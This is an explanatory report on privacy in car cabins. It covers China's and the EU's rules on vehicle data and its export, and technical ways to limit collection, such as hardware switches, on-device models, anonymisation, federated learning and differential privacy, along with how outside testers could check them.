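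If a foreign carmaker's engineers want to review clips from 4,000 cars in China, and each car carries three different people during the year, the clips show 12,000 people and the company needs a security assessment. For 3,000 cars and 9,000 people, a contract would be enough. The rules count each person once, but the company cannot count passengers accurately without knowing who they are. Using face recognition to identify them would make the privacy problem worse.

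In *China's New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines*, Huld lists several exemptions that do not depend on how many people's data is exported. They include transfers necessary for a contract with the person, such as buying a car across a border, for managing employees, or for protecting someone's life in an emergency. The contract exemption would be a doubtful basis for sending a Chinese driver's everyday conversations to a language model abroad, because a model in China could answer them.

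According to the law firm DLA Piper, the guidelines add three exemptions for cars: security flaws that the company has reported to the authorities, security incidents that it has reported to them, and source code that it has filed for a recall. An article on Mondaq gives a different list that includes research and public data. The translated text of the guidelines is a better guide than either summary.

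"Important data" is China's category for data that could harm national security or the public interest. Such data need a security assessment unless an exemption applies. The 2021 Provisions counted any personal information about more than 100,000 people as important data, but DLA Piper notes that the new guidelines no longer treat that number as decisive.

The full list of important data appears in *「自動車データ越境セキュリティガイドライン（2026年版）」および「個人情報越境認証弁法」など法規定の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. The list includes maps, street images and encryption keys, but has no entry for cabin audio or video. A recording of a passenger's conversation therefore doesn't normally count as important data, although a clear picture of a stranger's face on the pavement can. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect military sites and public order, but it has little to do with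 how private each recording is.

An in-car assistant could still send important data abroad. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) explain in *行稳致远*, an analysis by the law firm Han Kun, that remote commands to open the doors, start the car, steer or brake count as important data however few cars are involved. If a foreign server turned a Chinese driver's request into such a command, the carmaker might need a security assessment even for a single car, so it would be simpler to run the assistant in China.

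Companies that send data abroad must keep logs for at least three years. The systems that transmit the data must also keep a complete copy of the traffic for one week, in a form inspectors can read. This helps the authorities detect illegal transfers, but it also creates an extra copy of any recording sent, which someone could misuse.

The lawyers Zhao, Sima and Xu say the guidelines took effect immediately, while Mondaq gives 1 July 2026. The translated text has no effective date, which fits an immediate start slightly better. Both dates have passed, so the difference matters only for transfers in the first half of 2026.

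### The debate over Chinese cars in Europe

Chinese carmakers sold about 810,000 cars in Europe in 2025, almost twice as many as the year before, according to OSW. Its report argues that Europe should worry about these cars for the same reasons China worries about foreign ones. Both can record conversations, map sensitive sites and receive remote commands.

China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and OSW thinks this could extend to data that Chinese companies hold abroad. A European driver would probably never learn that the state had requested their data. A carmaker's promise not to share data therefore offers limited protection, even if the company means it.

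There is much less evidence that intelligence agencies have received data from these cars. OSW cites Lion Cage, a Norwegian project that found that about 90% of one Chinese electric car's outgoing communications went to China. They ranged from simple voice commands to location data. The finding doesn't show that any intelligence agency received them, and one car cannot represent a whole industry. It is still awkward for the manufacturer because, under China's own 2024 standard, cars in China should not send personal information directly abroad.

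Several governments are acting without waiting for better evidence. The United States is phasing in a ban on Chinese and Russian connected-car software, starting with model year 2027. Poland's defence ministry has prepared limits on Chinese-made cars in protected military areas. British media have reported that the UK's defence ministry warned staff not to hold sensitive conversations in cars.

Manufacturers say they obey local law. XPeng said in 2025 that it was committed to complying with British and EU privacy rules. Later that year, the Norwegian transport operator Ruter reported that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could remotely access the control systems of its buses. Yutong responded that it encrypted data from its EU vehicles, stored the data in Frankfurt and used it only for maintenance and improvement.

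Local storage is worth having, but it matters more who can open the files and who can send software to the vehicle. A company could answer its critics more convincingly by letting independent testers examine both kinds of access.

OSW recommends that the EU create its own security certification for connected cars, modeled on China's. Beijing would have little ground to object to checks that it already applies to Tesla. Certification would also be useful for cars from other countries, since any connected car can leak data or have security flaws. OSW adds that tougher rules could push Chinese companies to place more valuable work in Europe. That may appeal to governments, but it would also make the tests easier to dismiss as protectionism. The EU could best answer that charge by applying the same tests to every brand.

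BYD, NIO and XPeng all have models certified under the existing Chinese tests, but this is not enough to reassure Europeans. The tests cover cars for the Chinese market, and the same model may run different software and connect to different servers in Europe.

European privacy law can also block harmless transfers. According to Geopolitechs, for example, battery data linked to a VIN may count as personal data under the GDPR, so a manufacturer cannot simply send them to its engineers in China. The EU and China have held two rounds of talks on data transfers and agreed to set up a working group on cars. The talks have covered only non-personal data, which excludes what people say in the cabin.

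### The EU and China compared

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Default collection | The law requires protective defaults, but distraction warnings must come on at every start | The 2021 Provisions encourage no collection by default; a recommended standard keeps cabin cameras and microphones off until the driver turns them on |
| Local processing | Compulsory driver warnings must keep their data in a closed loop; for other functions, regulators recommend processing in the car | The Provisions encourage it; recommended standards limit what may leave, and voluntary tests check this |
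| Consent | Usually necessary to take data out of the car, except for a service the user requested; explicit consent is the usual condition for health data and biometric identification | Separate consent is usually necessary for cabin audio, video and images; recommended standards rule out permanent consent |
| Deletion | Companies must delete data they no longer need and normally answer requests within a month; driver warning systems must delete data immediately | Companies must delete sensitive personal information within ten working days of a request |
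| Export | Allowed to countries with adequate protection, with safeguards such as standard contracts, or under narrow exceptions; the number of people does not decide the route | The route depends on the number of people and the type of data; sensitive data about 10,000 people or more need a government assessment |
| State access | National laws set the conditions; regulators do not accept possible police requests as a reason to collect data | Companies must support intelligence work and cooperate with security agencies; a recommended standard also lets taxis and buses send cabin data to the authorities |

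## Technical ways to limit what is collected and what leaves the car

Regulators in the EU and China both prefer carmakers to process cabin data inside the car. Engineers can also choose sensors that collect less data, or alter recordings before upload. Collecting less is usually more reliable, because data that was never collected can't leak. But it can also remove more useful features. For example, a system that relies on a camera can't warn a distracted driver when the camera is covered.

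### Shutters, switches and simpler sensors

A shutter over the lens blocks the camera's view whatever the software does, even after a hack, and passengers can see that it is closed. It has to block near-infrared light as well as visible light, because driver-facing cameras use infrared and some plastics that look black let it through. Closing the shutter stops every function that needs the camera, so it suits a wide-angle cabin camera better than the camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road.

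A hardware microphone switch cuts the microphone's power or signal, whereas a mute button on the screen may only make the software ignore the sound. Hackers who controlled the software could undo the mute but not the switch. The switch has to cover every microphone in the car. One person Li and colleagues interviewed had seen a device on Amazon that emits ultrasonic noise to stop car microphones from picking up conversations. Such a jammer could also stop an emergency operator from hearing the driver.

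Radar can replace a camera for some jobs. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* rates it as more accurate than cameras or ultrasonic sensors for detecting a child left behind. Radar is less good at tracking several people. *PepDeTech* (2026), a study of anonymous ways to count people, cites research in which radar tracked one person with 98% accuracy but five people (a full car) with only 65%. Fixed seats should make tracking easier in a car than in a room, but carmakers would need to test this.

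Thermal sensors can collect even less. One system that *PepDeTech* describes combined a motion sensor with an 8 × 8 grid of temperature readings, which is far too coarse to show a face. Its counts were typically off by 0.35 people. But in a hot parked car, where detecting a child matters most, the seats can be as warm as skin, so the child would barely stand out.

Radar is not automatically anonymous. *Mask-Aware Spatiotemporal Classification of Millimeter-Wave Radar Point Cloud Sequences* notes that many ways of detecting people in a cabin rely on breathing and heartbeat, and *Radar-Based Identification of Individuals Using Heartbeat Features* (2026) uses heartbeat signals to tell people apart. *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!* (2025) used radar to reconstruct intelligible speech from vibrations caused by a loudspeaker, even through walls. A phone call over a car's speakers might be vulnerable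 too, though a moving car adds its own vibrations. A radar unit that outputs only "occupied" or "empty" would reduce the risk of both identification and eavesdropping.

### Keeping the computation in the car

A small language model can handle a narrow set of commands without the cloud. *Talk to Me, Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant for autonomous racecars that runs on a laptop. Further training on racing commands raised its model's accuracy from 27% to 98%, and the model outperformed larger cloud models on this task. The tests did not use transcripts from real races, so the 98% figure is probably optimistic. In-car commands such as heating a seat are similarly narrow, unlike conversations about subjects such as chemotherapy.

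Memory is one obstacle. A model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. *Compression Technique Interactions in Small Language Models* (2026) found that storing parameters in 8 bits cut memory use by 40–45% and accuracy by less than 0.5%. But combining one 4-bit format with one method of removing parameters broke the model in all 16 cases tested, though it still wrote fluent-looking text. The tests used only English.

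Small models also make mistakes that large ones rarely do. *Less Is More* (2026), which describes a phone word game, warns that small models may stop partway through an answer or produce a correctly formatted instruction with the wrong values. In a car, one of those values could be an address, so the software should check each instruction before carrying it out.

An assistant described as local may still use the cloud. *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management* (2025) presents a phone assistant that can pass difficult requests, along with their context, to a cloud model. In a car, an assistant with this design would handle a request for more heat locally but send a question about the side effects of chemotherapy to the cloud. Difficult questions are often private, so the assistant should ask permission before sending them.

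A driver monitoring system that deletes its images can still share more data than necessary. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* recommends giving other software a summary over time instead of a label for every frame. At 30 frames per second, one statement that the driver looked away for 10 of the last 30 seconds can replace 900 labels. Images also remain if another program has already copied them, or if a crash makes the car save them, as in the two Fords.

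*AUTOPSY* (Pape, Bkakria et al., 2025) proposes a "privacy manager" that sits between a car's sensors and its apps. Each app declares which data it needs and at what precision, and the manager can pass on only the result of a calculation. For example, a parking app might receive the car's zone but not its coordinates. The prototype ran faster than expected, though on better hardware than most cars have. The manager cannot take back data that an app has already received, or stop a dishonest company from using it for another purpose.

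### Masking faces before upload

If a carmaker needs video, software can find and blur the faces first, though it will miss some. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) describes a method that protected 97.8% of faces in a public set of road footage, more than any other method in the comparison. At that rate, 300 frames showing one passenger would leave the face uncovered in about seven, and one clear frame is enough to identify someone. Faces in a cabin are closer to the camera and should be easier to find, but infrared images and odd angles could cause other errors.

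Blurring also removes the eyes, which developers need to improve distraction warnings. Other methods try to hide a person's identity but preserve the direction of their gaze. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of these methods on nearly 100,000 face images. Only three stopped face recognition software from matching most people, with success rates of 93–96%. Seven succeeded at most 27% of the time, and two never did.

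Two of the three successful methods add noise that disrupts software. A human viewer could probably still recognise the person, so these methods would do little to stop employees from sharing clips of customers. The third method replaces the face but preserved gaze less well. It scored 0.75, where 1 means no change, compared with 0.92 and 0.94 for the noise methods. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of the field, describes gaze errors as critical for driver monitoring.

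Most of the methods that replace faces with generated ones also destroyed the slight colour changes from which software can measure a pulse. This protects people's privacy if the carmaker doesn't need to measure their pulse. But masking faces does not make a clip anonymous if the file still contains the car's VIN.

### Why removing a name is not enough

Even if a recording contains no name, software can identify the speaker by comparing it with another recording, such as a video on social media. Voice anonymisation keeps the words but changes the voice to sound like a different speaker. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAnon*, tested a system that does this live, with a delay of 340 to 500 milliseconds. They measured privacy by how often an attacker misjudged whether two recordings came from the same person. An error rate of 50% means the attacker did no better than guessing.

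| Measure | Original voice | Altered voice |
|---|---|---|
| Words transcribed wrongly | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| Emotions recognised correctly | 70% | 44% |
| Errors by an attacker who trained on ordinary voices | 5% | 49% |
| Errors by an attacker who trained on altered voices | Not applicable | 32% |
| The same, with a stronger attacker | Not applicable | 18% |

The protection looks almost perfect against the weakest attacker and much poorer against the strongest. Other voice-anonymization systems have similar drawbacks. In *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), which compared competing systems, speech recognition got 3.2–4.8% of words wrong with the systems that had the highest privacy. Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems*, found that every system they tested leaked some information about identity. With the worst one, the right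 speaker was among the top 50 candidates 45% of the time.

*Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (2026) found that one method made speech sound more neutral as privacy increased but preserved the words. People in a car may prefer this loss of emotion, though researchers usually count it as a drawback. A carmaker that needs only the words can more simply transcribe them in the car and never upload the voice.

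A transcript can identify a speaker even when the voice is disguised. Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, disguised the voices in recorded phone calls and tried to match speakers by their vocabulary and phrasing. They compared calls by the same person on different topics with calls by different people on the same topic, so that the topic could not reveal who was speaking. The attack became more accurate as it used more of each person's remarks. Assistants that keep months of conversations would give an attacker plenty of text to compare.

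Removing names and having a language model paraphrase the rest reduced this attack's success rate to around chance. A model small enough to run locally did nearly as well as GPT-5, so the transcript doesn't have to go to the cloud for anonymisation, which would defeat the purpose. But the rewriting lost some of the meaning, and the attacker might have done better with paraphrased examples to learn from. Paraphrasing also doesn't help if the facts themselves identify someone, such as a request to go to a particular flat before a chemotherapy appointment.

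A repeated route works like a name. Few people travel between the same house and the same workplace every day, so anyone who can look up the two addresses can probably identify the driver. Adding random noise to the location helps on one trip, but fresh noise on every trip averages out:

typical error of the average = typical error of one reading ÷ √number of readings

If the noise typically shifts the reported location of a driver's home by 200 metres, the average of the locations reported over 100 trips will be only about 20 metres off. The car could avoid this by always reporting the same wrong point for home. Pape and colleagues built a demonstration app that shifts the car's location and shows the driver how each new disclosure affects the privacy of the whole journey.

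### Training without collecting the recordings

Federated learning lets a carmaker improve a model without gathering everyone's recordings:

1. The company sends its current model to many cars.
2. Each car trains the model on its own recordings.
3. The cars send back only the changes to the model's parameters, called an update.
4. The company averages the updates and sends out a new model.

According to *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025), models trained with federated learning to detect drowsiness or distraction can be nearly as accurate as those trained on pooled data. But most experiments use images that people have already labelled. Images from a real car have no labels showing whether the driver was distracted, and asking the driver would be annoying and unreliable.

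Updates can leak information because each one depends on the recordings used to compute it. An attacker who has an update and the model can start with a random image and adjust it until it would produce almost the same update. The result may resemble the original image, especially if the car trained on only a few images. Encryption can let the company add up the updates without reading individual ones, but the finished model may still reveal something about its training data.

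Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. A randomised procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of results S:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Including one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

Suppose 1,000 cars report whether their drivers were drowsy this week. Each car gives the true answer with a probability of 75% and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from a drowsy driver's car as from an alert driver's, so e^ε is 3, ε is about 1.1 and δ is zero. If 200 drivers were drowsy, the company should expect 150 true and 200 false "yes" answers. It can work backwards from the total:

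(350 − 250) ÷ 0.5 = 200 drowsy drivers

The estimate will typically be off by about 27, which is accurate enough for fleet statistics. A single "yes" reveals little about a driver, since fewer than half of the "yes" reports are true. Repeated reports weaken this protection. After ten weekly reports, each randomized afresh, ε can reach 11, and the limit on the ratio rises from 3 to about 59,000.

*SecureDrive-FL* (Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on more than 50,000 images of drivers. The software had to distinguish ten activities, such as texting, drinking and talking to a passenger. Six simulated cars, each with images of three to five drivers, trained a model over 120 rounds.

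| Method | Accuracy | ε after 120 rounds | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning alone | 93.8% | No guarantee | 1× |
| With encrypted updates | 95.8% | No guarantee | 3.3× |
| With differential privacy | 80.0% | 48.9 | 23× |
| With differential privacy and partial encryption | 82.2% | 48.9 | 25× |

Encryption did not reduce accuracy, while differential privacy more than tripled the share of wrong answers. Its formal privacy guarantee was also extremely weak. The privacy-loss limit, ε, was 4 for a single round but 48.9 in total, which allows one record to make a result about 2 × 10²¹ times as likely. This is a worst-case limit, so actual leakage may be far smaller, but the study did not measure how much an attacker could recover. Results might be better with a large fleet, because noise from thousands of cars partly cancels out.

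Leaving the recordings in the cars also makes sabotage harder to spot. When two of the six simulated cars sent malicious updates, the accuracy of ordinary federated learning fell to 10.4%, about the same as guessing. With differential privacy, which limits the influence of each training image, the model still reached 74%.

### Controls for passengers, borrowers and renters

A recording light is most trustworthy if it shares a power supply with the camera, so that software cannot turn on one without the other. But in a new European car the distraction camera may run on every trip, and passengers would soon ignore a light that was always on. They need to know whether the car is saving or sending images, which a power light can't show. A separate icon could show this, but passengers would have to trust the software that controls it.

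Li and colleagues suggest quick presets, such as one that turns on the camera and microphone when a ride-hailing passenger gets in and turns them off when the ride ends. They also propose privacy modes linked to each driver's account, similar to guest mode on a computer. Passengers rarely have an account, so a car should treat anyone it hasn't identified as a guest who hasn't agreed to any data collection. The car then wouldn't need to recognise people's faces to protect their privacy.

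Separate settings for each seat are easy to apply to pressure sensors but difficult to apply to a microphone, which picks up everyone. Software can suppress the sound from one seat, but some of it will remain. If one passenger objects to recording, it is safer to stop saving any cabin audio.

Rental cars could delete a customer's data automatically when the contract ends. A quick method is to encrypt each renter's data with a separate key and then destroy the key, which makes every copy in the car unreadable. Destroying the key doesn't affect data the car has already uploaded or an account that remains signed in elsewhere. The rental company might want to keep evidence of a crash, so it should tell renters beforehand what it will save.

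There is little evidence on how well such controls work in cars. Li and colleagues based their proposals on interviews and did not build or test them. A useful trial would ask people to borrow a car, stop it from saving their voices and wipe their data before returning it. Researchers could then count how many succeeded and how many wrongly believed they had.

### What an outsider could check

Some protections are easy to inspect. A technician can use an infrared camera to test a shutter and a meter to check that a microphone switch breaks the circuit. A participant in Li and colleagues' study noted that some carmakers' service manuals show where the sensors are, which would help testers find them all.

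An owner can cut the car's internet connection and see whether the assistant still works. If it does, it can run locally, but it might still upload the conversation once the connection returns. To check for this, testers can compare the data a car sends after silent trips with the data it sends after trips with conversation. They would need to capture mobile data as well as Wi-Fi, and to keep measuring for days in case the car delays its uploads.

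Audio is much easier to detect this way than text. Ten minutes of speech at 24 kilobits per second is about 1.8 megabytes, while a 1,500-word transcript is only about 9 kilobytes and could go unnoticed among routine messages. To confirm that no transcripts are being sent, testers would need the carmaker's help to decrypt the traffic.

Testers can check deletion by saying an invented phrase in the car, wiping the data and then searching the storage for the phrase. They may need the carmaker's encryption keys for this too. As with China's voluntary tests, inspecting a car cannot show what happens on the company's servers or after a software update. An audit could cover the servers. For updates, carmakers could publish a digital fingerprint of each version that independent testers have examined, so owners could check whether their cars run the same software.
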